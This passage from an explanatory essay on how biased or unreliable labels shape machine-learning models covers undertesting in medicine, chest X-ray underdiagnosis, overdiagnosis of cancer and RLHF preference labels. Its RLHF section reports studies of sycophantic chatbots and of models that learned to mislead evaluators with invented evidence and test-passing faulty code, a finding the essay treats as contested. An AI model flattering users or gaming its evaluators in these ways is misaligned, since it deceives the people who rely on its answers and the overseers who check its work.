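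The gap may also come from too much testing of White patients. Stempniak, in *White patients undergo higher rates of diagnostic imaging in the ED*, reports a study in which White patients discharged from emergency departments had more tests that led to no specific diagnosis. The researchers thought this might reflect overuse among White patients, but they also worried about missed diagnoses among Black patients. Only the missed diagnoses would bias the labels. Extra tests that find nothing don't change them, because negative and missing results are both labeled "healthy".

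Researchers can look for missed strokes because later evidence often reveals one that the first doctor overlooked. Using Florida data, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* that doctors were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. This is much better evidence of undertesting than a difference in testing rates alone. But even when doctors miss strokes twice as often in one group, the difference in r, the share of strokes recorded, can be small. If they missed 5% of strokes in one group and 10% in the other, r would be 95% and 90%.

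### Chest X-ray models

Everyone in a chest X-ray dataset has had the test, so the remaining problem is how someone read it. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections, which together held about 707,000 images from 130,000 patients. Each image had labels for various diseases and a "no finding" label if none was present. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model marked "no finding".

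In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in a second collection and in the combined data. In the third, from the US National Institutes of Health hospital, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the collection had only 37 "no finding" images for people over 80, and the hospital admits patients selectively for research.

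Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that the labels contributed to the gap. The labels came from radiologists' reports, and doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. However, the study measured the models' errors against those labels, so the reported gap includes only cases where the radiologist recorded a disease and the model did not.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022), a direct reply to the study, argues that the study's design cannot show how much of the gap comes from biased annotation and how much from differences in who the patients are and how common disease is among them.

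Suppose half of older patients and a tenth of younger patients have a lung disease. In both age groups, 70% of ill patients have an obvious mark on the X-ray and 30% have a faint one. A tenth of healthy patients also have a faint mark. Out of 1,000 older patients, 150 ill people and 50 healthy people have faint marks, so an older patient with a faint mark is 75% likely to be ill. Out of 1,000 younger patients, 30 ill people and 90 healthy people have faint marks, so the likelihood is 25%. A model that can tell patients' ages and flags anyone with more than a 50% risk will flag the older patients with faint marks and clear the younger ones. It will miss 30% of the younger patients who are ill and none of the older ones, and it will raise false alarms for 10% of healthy older patients and no healthy younger ones. These error rates differ even though all the labels and predicted risks are correct.

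Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues stressed that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, which they took as evidence of selective underdiagnosis rather than general noise. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, but a difference in how common the disease is would, and patients under 20 in their data had far less recorded disease. The gap in missed disease is therefore weak evidence about the labels, though the missed patients are still ill and a hospital might well decide to use a lower threshold for young patients.

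Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, that breast tissue can obscure parts of a chest X-ray, so some diseases may be harder to see in women. They discuss an experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including collapsed lungs, a gap that more images of women would not fix.

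Labelling software adds errors of its own. The creators of these collections used programs to extract labels from the written reports instead of having radiologists label each image by hand. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study of fairness in chest X-ray models, called the results "silver" labels at best. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed out that nobody had examined how well the programs worked for different groups of patients. Petersen and colleagues explain that if the software makes random mistakes more often for one group, a model can look worse for that group than it really is.

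Pooling data from several hospitals probably does not solve this. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested whether models could identify which public collection a chest X-ray came from, and concluded that even large, carefully curated collections can have biases that make this possible. A model that recognises which hospital an image came from could also learn how often that hospital's radiologists report disease, and use that rate in its predictions.

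Label bias may have contributed to the results of the X-ray studies, but the size of its effect is unknown. Measuring it would require other evidence of who was ill, of the kind researchers have used for knee pain and missed heart attacks.

### Diseases without an agreed answer

For some conditions, even a second look by the best experts would not give a correct label. Pathologists diagnose early cancers by examining tissue under a microscope, and they often disagree about borderline cases. Adamson and Welch (2019) argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* that machine learning cannot resolve these disagreements. The software learns from pathologists' diagnoses, and as Adamson told Cancerworld, cancer has no "histopathological gold standard" for checking them.

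Part of the difficulty is how cancer is defined. According to Healthcare IT News, Adamson and Welch describe cancer as a process over time in which a tumour is destined to cause symptoms. A pathologist sees only one moment of that process. Some growths that look like cancer would never have harmed the patient, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. In the notation used so far, f is above zero, because the records list some people as ill who don't have the illness that matters. These entries are hard to correct afterwards, because once a surgeon has removed a growth, nobody can observe what it would have done.

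Suppose three out of five pathologists would call a certain kind of growth cancer. If one pathologist labels each slide, a well-trained model will give such growths a score of 60%. That score is the chance that a pathologist would call the growth cancer, not the chance that it is cancer. The chance that it will harm the patient could be 5% or 90%. Having a panel label the slides by majority vote is worse in one respect, because all these slides are then labeled "cancer" and the data no longer show the disagreement.

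In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch propose keeping the disagreement among pathologists by training AI to recognise an intermediate category between "cancer" and "not cancer". They argue that patients should be more optimistic when pathologists disagree about an early cancer than when all of them think it obvious. This seems sensible, although a category based on disagreement still measures pathologists' opinions. Researchers would have to follow patients over time to learn how many of these growths become dangerous.

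Overdiagnosis also complicates the earlier account of undertesting. If doctors screen one group more heavily, they will find more harmless growths in it, and a model trained on those diagnoses will predict a higher cancer risk for its members. The less-screened group's diagnosis rate may then be more accurate, in which case raising its predicted risk to match the other group's would send more people for treatment they don't need. Adamson warns in *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed* that software built to detect tumours at their earliest stages may find more of these harmless growths.

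### Writing down where a label came from

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) makes 29 recommendations in two sets, developed after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. One covers what the people who compile datasets should disclose about their contents and limitations, and the other covers how developers should look for biases that could harm particular groups. If a dataset comes with no account of its limitations, users should count that as a limitation too.

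Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, deal more directly with labels. They want researchers to state separately what they hope to predict, which variable stands in for it, and how the recorded label came about. A reader should be able to trace a label back to the clinical visit and see which patients the researchers excluded and which hospitals contributed. This matters even when the data look consistent, because a diagnosis code can stay the same while hospitals change how they use it. They offer ten questions that journal editors can paste into a review form, and reserve a full review for studies that make claims about matters such as patient subgroups or clinical use. The scheme comes from conceptual analysis, so it remains to be seen whether reviewers who use it catch more bad labels.

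Documentation can alert developers to possible undertesting if it states that untested patients count as negative and gives testing rates for each group, but it can't show how many of the untested patients were ill. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will object to the label. The use of cost in care-management algorithms was publicly known, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost.

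## How well do preference labels measure human values?

Companies that train chatbots have no record, such as an arrest record or lab result, that shows which of two answers is better, so they ask people to choose. They usually train the model on those choices using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, a and b, and marks the one they prefer. This mark is a preference label. Developers collect many thousands of them and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

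P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards should each win half the time. A response with a reward 1 higher than the other's should win 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 higher should win 88%. Fitting adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

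Developers then train the chatbot to write responses with high rewards, subtracting a penalty if it moves too far from the version they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this training:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, has the chatbot write N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

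The recorded label Y is the rater's choice, and the target Y\* is whatever the developers hope that choice reflects. Suppose the developers want accurate answers to hard factual questions, but raters have no time to check the answers. When two answers sound equally confident, raters pick the correct one 60% of the time. When two answers are equally accurate, raters pick the more confident one 70% of the time. If the two effects add up, the fitted reward is ln(60/40) = 0.41 for being correct and ln(70/30) = 0.85 for sounding confident. The table shows how training with β = 1 changes a chatbot that starts out giving four kinds of answer equally often.

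| Answer | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged and wrong | 0 | 25% | 12% |
| Hedged and correct | 0.41 | 25% | 18% |
| Confident and wrong | 0.85 | 25% | 28% |
| Confident and correct | 1.25 | 25% | 42% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, so the labels help somewhat. But confidence rises more, to 70%, and confident errors become more common. When every answer the chatbot can write to a question is wrong, the rewards differ only because of wording, and training raises the share of confident errors from 50% to 70%, or to 93% if β = 3.

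As in the clinic example, a test on new labels from the same people would not reveal the problem. These raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one 61% of the time, so a reward model that rewarded only accuracy would score worse on that test than one that also rewarded confidence.

### Sycophancy

Real raters have a similar bias toward answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots and found that all of them tended to match users' beliefs at the expense of the truth, which is called sycophancy. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

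Those chatbots are long out of date, but the researchers also studied the labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses, and had GPT-4 describe how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features. They then predicted the choices from the features, using the same σ as above. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

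In another test, crowdworkers without internet access compared two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The test was severe because a preference model had picked each persuasive reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They were judging somebody else's misconception, so they had no reason to feel flattered by the agreement.

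Agreeing with a user is often right, which complicates this research. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of test items. Each gap below is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

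| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong on a moral question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta conclude that raters' general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation of sycophancy. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because Sharma and colleagues held truthfulness and other features constant, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the responses as they were. A reward model could also learn to reward agreement itself from many examples in which agreement was deserved.

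Chatbot Arena stands out in the last column. Its voters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this worsens sycophancy, because a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will mark down a reply that corrects it. The Arena figure fits their conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and on contested factual claims Arena's gap was slightly smaller than HH-RLHF's.

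Shapira and colleagues also worked out when raters' choices produce a reward model that favours agreement. This depends on how lopsided the choices are in each kind of comparison, not only on how often raters choose agreement overall. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, and 2% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous. If the ten kinds are equally common, raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting the user depends on ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters choosing agreement. This quantity is +0.41 in each of the nine kinds and −3.89 in the tenth, so the average reward is very slightly higher for correcting the user.

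Researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with the user over being correct. They took factual questions to which the user had added a false belief or an unfounded objection, generated 64 responses to each that went along with the user and 64 that stayed correct, and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling made the chatbot more sycophantic as N grew, and on the rest it made the chatbot less so. Training on all the prompts would therefore reinforce correct answers on most of them but sycophantic answers on the others.

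Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on preference labels. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the raw text predictor to the finished chatbot. The raw models already leaned towards an answer that somebody suggested in the prompt, and more so if that person was a professor. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objected came mostly from later training, but it appeared as soon as developers had fine-tuned the models on example answers, before they used any preference labels. Training on preferences then reduced this tendency in one model family, Tülu 3, while in another, OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so larger chatbots in longer conversations may behave differently.

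The problem has persisted in products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5, judged people's actions and opinions when replying to the user and when evaluating the same material independently. The replies shifted towards agreement or taking no position. A model can therefore give the user a more favourable verdict than it gives in an independent evaluation, and if raters reward that verdict, RLHF does not train the model to stop.

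### Did RLHF teach models to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. On a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check a model's answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). On a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with accuracy before and after RLHF.

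Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three experiments, while accuracy barely changed. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. However, the programming experiment rewarded models for passing the two easiest tests for each problem instead of using preference labels. The researchers chose this reward to imitate how the students checked programs.

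In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When Chandna and colleagues fixed them in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

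The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models deceptive, but better evidence of how often hurried raters accept wrong answers. The 41% figure comes from a model's answers before RLHF, so flaws in the study's RLHF training should hardly affect it. Preference labels from people who accept two in five wrong answers would have a large error rate whether or not a model learned to exploit it.

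### Do raters have stable preferences?

All of this assumes that a rater has a preference to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it.

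Wu recruited 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained half of their choices. For four of those choices, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected response labeled as the worker's choice. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and either missed or did not mention the other 91%.

The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because real annotation platforms do not swap responses after the choice. In 21% of the swapped trials, workers explained their choice by praising something found only in the response they had rejected. In 35%, the explanation still fitted their original choice, which suggests that they had a reason for it. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". It is more worrying for anyone collecting labels that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs,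 when chance would give 50%.

Replacing people with AI judges brings different weaknesses. Wu had fifteen language models choose between responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models had given only a letter without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted it significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Under open pressure, when the experimenter said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. This last figure excludes two models because of a coding error.

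Wu also trained reward models after swapping some labels at random. Random swaps pull preferences towards 50% without reversing them. If 70% of raters prefer a to b and 10% of the labels are swapped, 66% of the labels still favour a. Accordingly, swapping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's test accuracy by only 0.9 points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. The average difference in reward between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at 16% swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Swaps did far more damage when they fell on close calls, where raters are probably also least sure.

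*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that many labels do not record a preference. In a 1964 study of public opinion, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such "non-attitudes", where a person has no opinion but answers anyway, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

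They looked for both in two datasets with scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When PluriHarms prompts had the same meaning, 71% of the paired scores differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30.

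Most people were therefore fairly consistent about harm. The researchers classified 57% of 44 inconsistent PRISM cases as non-attitudes, but they had picked these cases because the scores conflicted, so the figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. Many of the cases also concerned trivial content, such as "Hello", which people don't score based on their values.

Inconsistency matters more if it pushes scores in one direction. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable answers make harmful content look safer. It could also be an effect of the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything 95 will look consistent whether or not those scores are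 accurate.

They consider whether raters are just careless, but the inconsistencies persisted among those who passed attention checks. They also agree that training on a rater's choices can be reasonable when the rater picks a over b in 75% of contexts, since this may reflect a weak but real preference. Another objection is that developers may rely less on preferences as they train more on answers that a program can check, although human judgement still shapes safety training and evaluation. The hardest case for their method is one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who always takes it to mean "comforting". Both would pass every consistency check, even though their labels would measure different things.

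### Three psychiatrists

Better-qualified raters do not necessarily agree with each other more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses by four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, then scored eight aspects of the responses from 1 to 5.

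The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Raters disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD.

Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this aspect, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. In interviews, the first psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. For the colleague, it was enough that the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

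Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more calibration would not remove it. The pattern on that one aspect supports them, since carelessness is unlikely to have produced it. The low overall correlations are weaker evidence. If the chatbots' responses were similar in quality, small differences between raters would account for much of the variation, and the average deviation was only about half a point. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study did not measure how consistent each one was. The sample was also small, with three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and the researchers present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur.

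Part of the dispute is factual. One of the psychiatrists worried that a cold but safe response would make people close the chat and not try again. Researchers could test this by following users, but that would not settle how much risk of dependence on a chatbot is worth accepting to reach people who have no other help.

### Is there a true value for the label to miss?

Strokes and drug sales happen whether or not a doctor or an officer notices them, so Y\* exists apart from the records, even if it is hard to observe. But one of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and there may be no fact about what people value beyond what they would say after thinking it over.

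One view is that preferences are all there is to measure. Many economists treat a person's welfare as the satisfaction of their preferences, and on the strictest version a preference is just what the person chooses. Raters who like confident answers are then not mistaken, and Y equals Y\* by definition. This view is attractive because it stops developers from overruling people about their own good. It is also plausible for tone, length or humour, where it's hard to say what else would make one reply better than another.

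The view works badly for the person who scored the reactor requests 100 and 0, whose values presumably did not change with the wording. It also works badly for sycophancy, because somebody who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants to know, and would withdraw their approval of a pleasant answer on learning that it was false. Defenders can reply that the preferences that count are those people would have with full information and time to reflect. This brings back a Y\* that raters can get wrong, and researchers can get closer to it by giving raters more time and better sources. But people may reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect, and nobody can infer the answer from their behaviour, because the same choices fit many combinations of values and mistakes. Adjusting for raters' cognitive biases has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which of their tendencies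 are biases.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences do not adequately represent values. A ranking of two replies does not record why one is better, for example because it is honest or kind, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the system be trained to meet them. Raters would then judge whether a reply meets those standards, regardless of which reply they prefer.

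That would have helped with the chatbot's limits, where a written rule could settle whether a reply must mention that it comes from an AI. But much of the difficulty then shifts to getting people to agree on the standard and raters to apply it. The three psychiatrists shared written criteria and had practised using them, but still interpreted them differently.

Others hold that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in values, and that treating it as error is a mistake. Suppose 60% of people want blunt comments on their writing, 40% want gentle ones, and every rater reports their preference accurately. A single reward model trained on these labels scores bluntness 0.41 higher than gentleness. A chatbot that starts out blunt half the time and trains on this reward with β = 5 will be blunt 88% of the time, including with people who wanted gentleness. The harm comes from merging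 accurate labels into one score, so more labels of the same kind would not reduce it.

Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they start and keeping their ratings separate. Ghafouri and colleagues also support plural methods, but only for people who hold a view, because otherwise developers would be preserving random answers. Asking the same question again in different words is an easy way to tell some of these cases apart. But consistent answers can still be factually wrong, as when clinicians all overlook the same signs.

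A single preference label can mix all of these. A rater who compares two replies about a medicine may be judging whether the dose is right, whether the tone is kind, and how strongly to urge a visit to the doctor. A pharmacist could check the dose, the user is the best judge of the tone, and reasonable doctors may differ about the visit. The label records only which reply the rater chose, so it gives the reward model no information about which of the three judgments decided the choice.

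## Does a model copy, amplify or reverse its labellers' bias?

A perfect learner reproduces the recorded labels, but a model's decisions can still be less biased than those of the people who labelled its data, more biased, or biased in the opposite direction. Much depends on how consistent the labellers were and on how the dataset handles cases nobody labelled.

### Models that beat the people they copy

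By the 1960s, some psychologists suspected that a simple formula built to imitate an expert could be more accurate than the expert. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

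The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to one of 0.31. Goldberg's equations show where it came from:

psychologist's accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + extra insight

formula's accuracy = G · Rₑ

Rₑ, the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores, was 0.46. G measures how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with that best one, and averaged 0.68. Rₛ measures how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and averaged 0.77. It is below 1 largely because people rate the same patient differently on different days. The extra insight comes from patterns that a weighted sum misses, and added about 0.05 to the psychologist's accuracy. The formula lacks that 0.05, but its accuracy isn't multiplied by Rₛ, a step that lowers the psychologist's accuracy by 0.07.

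The formula does not improve G. Accuracy would have been 0.46 with the best weights instead of 0.31, and the formula recovers none of that difference. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some information, a model of them will misuse it too. Franglen's program did this with applicants' names at St George's.

When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average had an accuracy of 0.35, and a formula fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so a developer who pools many raters' labels can expect little further gain from using a model to remove it. The errors left in the pooled labels will mostly be ones the raters share.

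*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives good reason to doubt that a formula fitted to an expert's judgements works by separating the expert's wisdom from the noise. In one study, students predicted other students' grades with an average accuracy of 0.33, and formulas fitted to their predictions reached 0.50. But formulas with random weights, constrained only to count each fact in the right direction, reached 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. Equal weights beat the formulas fitted to judges in all five studies that Dawes compared. The experts' main contribution was knowing which facts mattered and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. This is a problem when the bias is in the direction itself, as when assessors count a foreign name against an applicant, because the formula preserves direction better than it preserves the rest of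 their judgement.

In a modern parallel, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict judges' bail decisions. They concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that a key problem was that judges treated noise as informative.

### How a cut-off amplifies a small bias

In the clinic example, the hospital shared out appointments in proportion to the predicted risks, 18% for group A and 12% for the equally ill group B, so group A got 60% of them. If the hospital had instead offered appointments to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, group A would have got all of them and group B none, even though the predictions were the same.

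Glickman and Sharot measured this kind of amplification in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Fifty people glanced at arrays of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

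The researchers suspected that inconsistent labels were responsible, so they trained the classifier on two artificial sets, each with 53% of the labels marked "more sad". In the first set, the labels were correct except for the few switched to create the bias, and the classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. In the second set, the labels were random, and the classifier called every array sad.

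The last result can be explained by the labels. If they are random, the faces contain no information about them, and the best estimate for every array is a 53% chance of "sad". A program that outputs the likelier answer will then output "sad" every time. With clean labels, most arrays have probabilities near 0 or 1, so a slight bias changes few answers. Inconsistent labellers therefore do not always make a model fairer.

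Inconsistency can also help, as Cowgill (2020) shows in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview, one from a famous college and one from an unknown college. The famous-college candidates would pass the interview 30% of the time and the others 60%, but the recruiter is biased towards famous colleges. The dataset counts a candidate as a success only if they were interviewed and passed, so everyone who wasn't interviewed counts as a failure. The table shows the results for 100 such pairs.

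| Times recruiter picks unknown college | Recorded passes, unknown college | Recorded passes, famous college | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | Famous college every time |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | Famous college every time |
| 40 | 24 | 18 | Unknown college every time |

In the first row, the model copies the recruiter exactly. In the second, it amplifies the bias, because candidates from unknown colleges used to get 20 interviews and now get none. In the third, the recruiter's lapses from the bias produced enough evidence for the model to overturn it. The switch happens when the recruiter picks the better candidate a third of the time. Cowgill also notes that a model fits past decisions best where people were most consistently biased, so developers seeking a good fit will tend to avoid the settings where a model could help most.

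Cowgill tested the theory at a company hiring software engineers, where an algorithm trained on past interview results overrode the human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates selected only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview and get an offer than candidates selected by both. The algorithm-only group also included more women, racial minorities and graduates of non-elite colleges. As the theory predicts, the gains were largest among people whom screeners had usually rejected but had judged inconsistently. This is good evidence that a model can improve on biased labellers, but it comes from one company, and the algorithm needed the company to have already interviewed some of the people its screeners usually rejected.

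### Bias reversal

The common saying "bias in, bias out", which Mayson used as the title of a law review article, does not always hold. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, prove that under certain conditions, the more biased people are against a group, the more a model trained on their records favours it.

Suppose police stop 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. An officer observes each person's behaviour and correctly estimates the chance that they are carrying contraband. In both groups, these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so half of each group is carrying contraband. The officers are biased against group B, and search its members when the chance is above 0.3, but search members of group A only when it is above 0.5. The data do not record the behaviour that the officers saw, so the model can base its predictions only on each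 person's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband | 500 | 500 |
| Searched | 500 | 700 |
| Searched and found carrying | 375 | 455 |
| Carrying but not searched | 125 | 45 |
| **Rate the model learns if the label is:** | | |
| Contraband, searched people only | 75% | 65% |
| Contraband, unsearched people stored as innocent | 37.5% | 45.5% |
| The officer's decision to search | 50% | 70% |

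The model rates group B as safer when it is trained only on people who were searched. Officers searched only the most suspicious half of group A, so the searched members don't represent the rest of the group. In group B they searched more people with little reason, which lowered the success rate towards the true 50%. If they had searched everybody in group B, the model's estimate for that group would be exactly right. The reversal is not fair, because it comes from exaggerating group A's risk more than group B's.

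If the data team records unsearched people as innocent, the same searches make group B look more dangerous. A model trained to predict the search decision itself disfavours group B even more. The officers' behaviour is identical in all three rows, so knowing that a model was "trained on biased police data" is not enough to predict which group it will disfavour.

Reversal requires selective labels, a lower risk threshold for searching one group, and officers who notice something informative that the data leave out. If the data included everything informative that officers noticed, the model could compare people with the same risk. Someone with a 60% risk would be carrying contraband 60% of the time in either group, so the selection would do no harm. The search results must also be recorded accurately. If officers failed to record a fifth of the contraband they found on group A, the group's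 recorded success rate would drop from 75% to 60%, below group B's 65%, and the reversal would disappear.

The argument also works when bias produces fewer labels instead of more. If a manager hires members of one group only when they are exceptionally promising, those hired will do exceptionally well, and a model trained on employees' performance will overrate the group's other applicants. If the company instead uses "hired" as the label, the model will underrate them.

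Rambachan and Roth checked the mathematics using records of searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They treated some searches as if they had not happened, varying how biased the remaining ones were against Black people, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the models. As the bias grew, a model trained on search results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. Because the researchers created the bias themselves, the exercise shows that the effect can hold in messy data, but not that New York's actual police data produce it. They also warn that officers who rely on stereotypes, or who judge one group less accurately, may not fit their mathematical model. If developers leave race out and the other features reveal it only partly, the gap between groups can widen or narrow.

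The second of the three label rows covers the medical models discussed earlier that count untested patients as healthy, and also police databases, which show no discovered crime in places where no officer went.

### When patrols follow their own records

In the cases so far, the labels stay fixed while a model learns from them. But in predictive policing, the predictions determine where officers go, and the officers then produce the next labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

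The urn contains one red ball for each recorded crime in area A and one black ball for each in area B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the only officer patrols the area matching its colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

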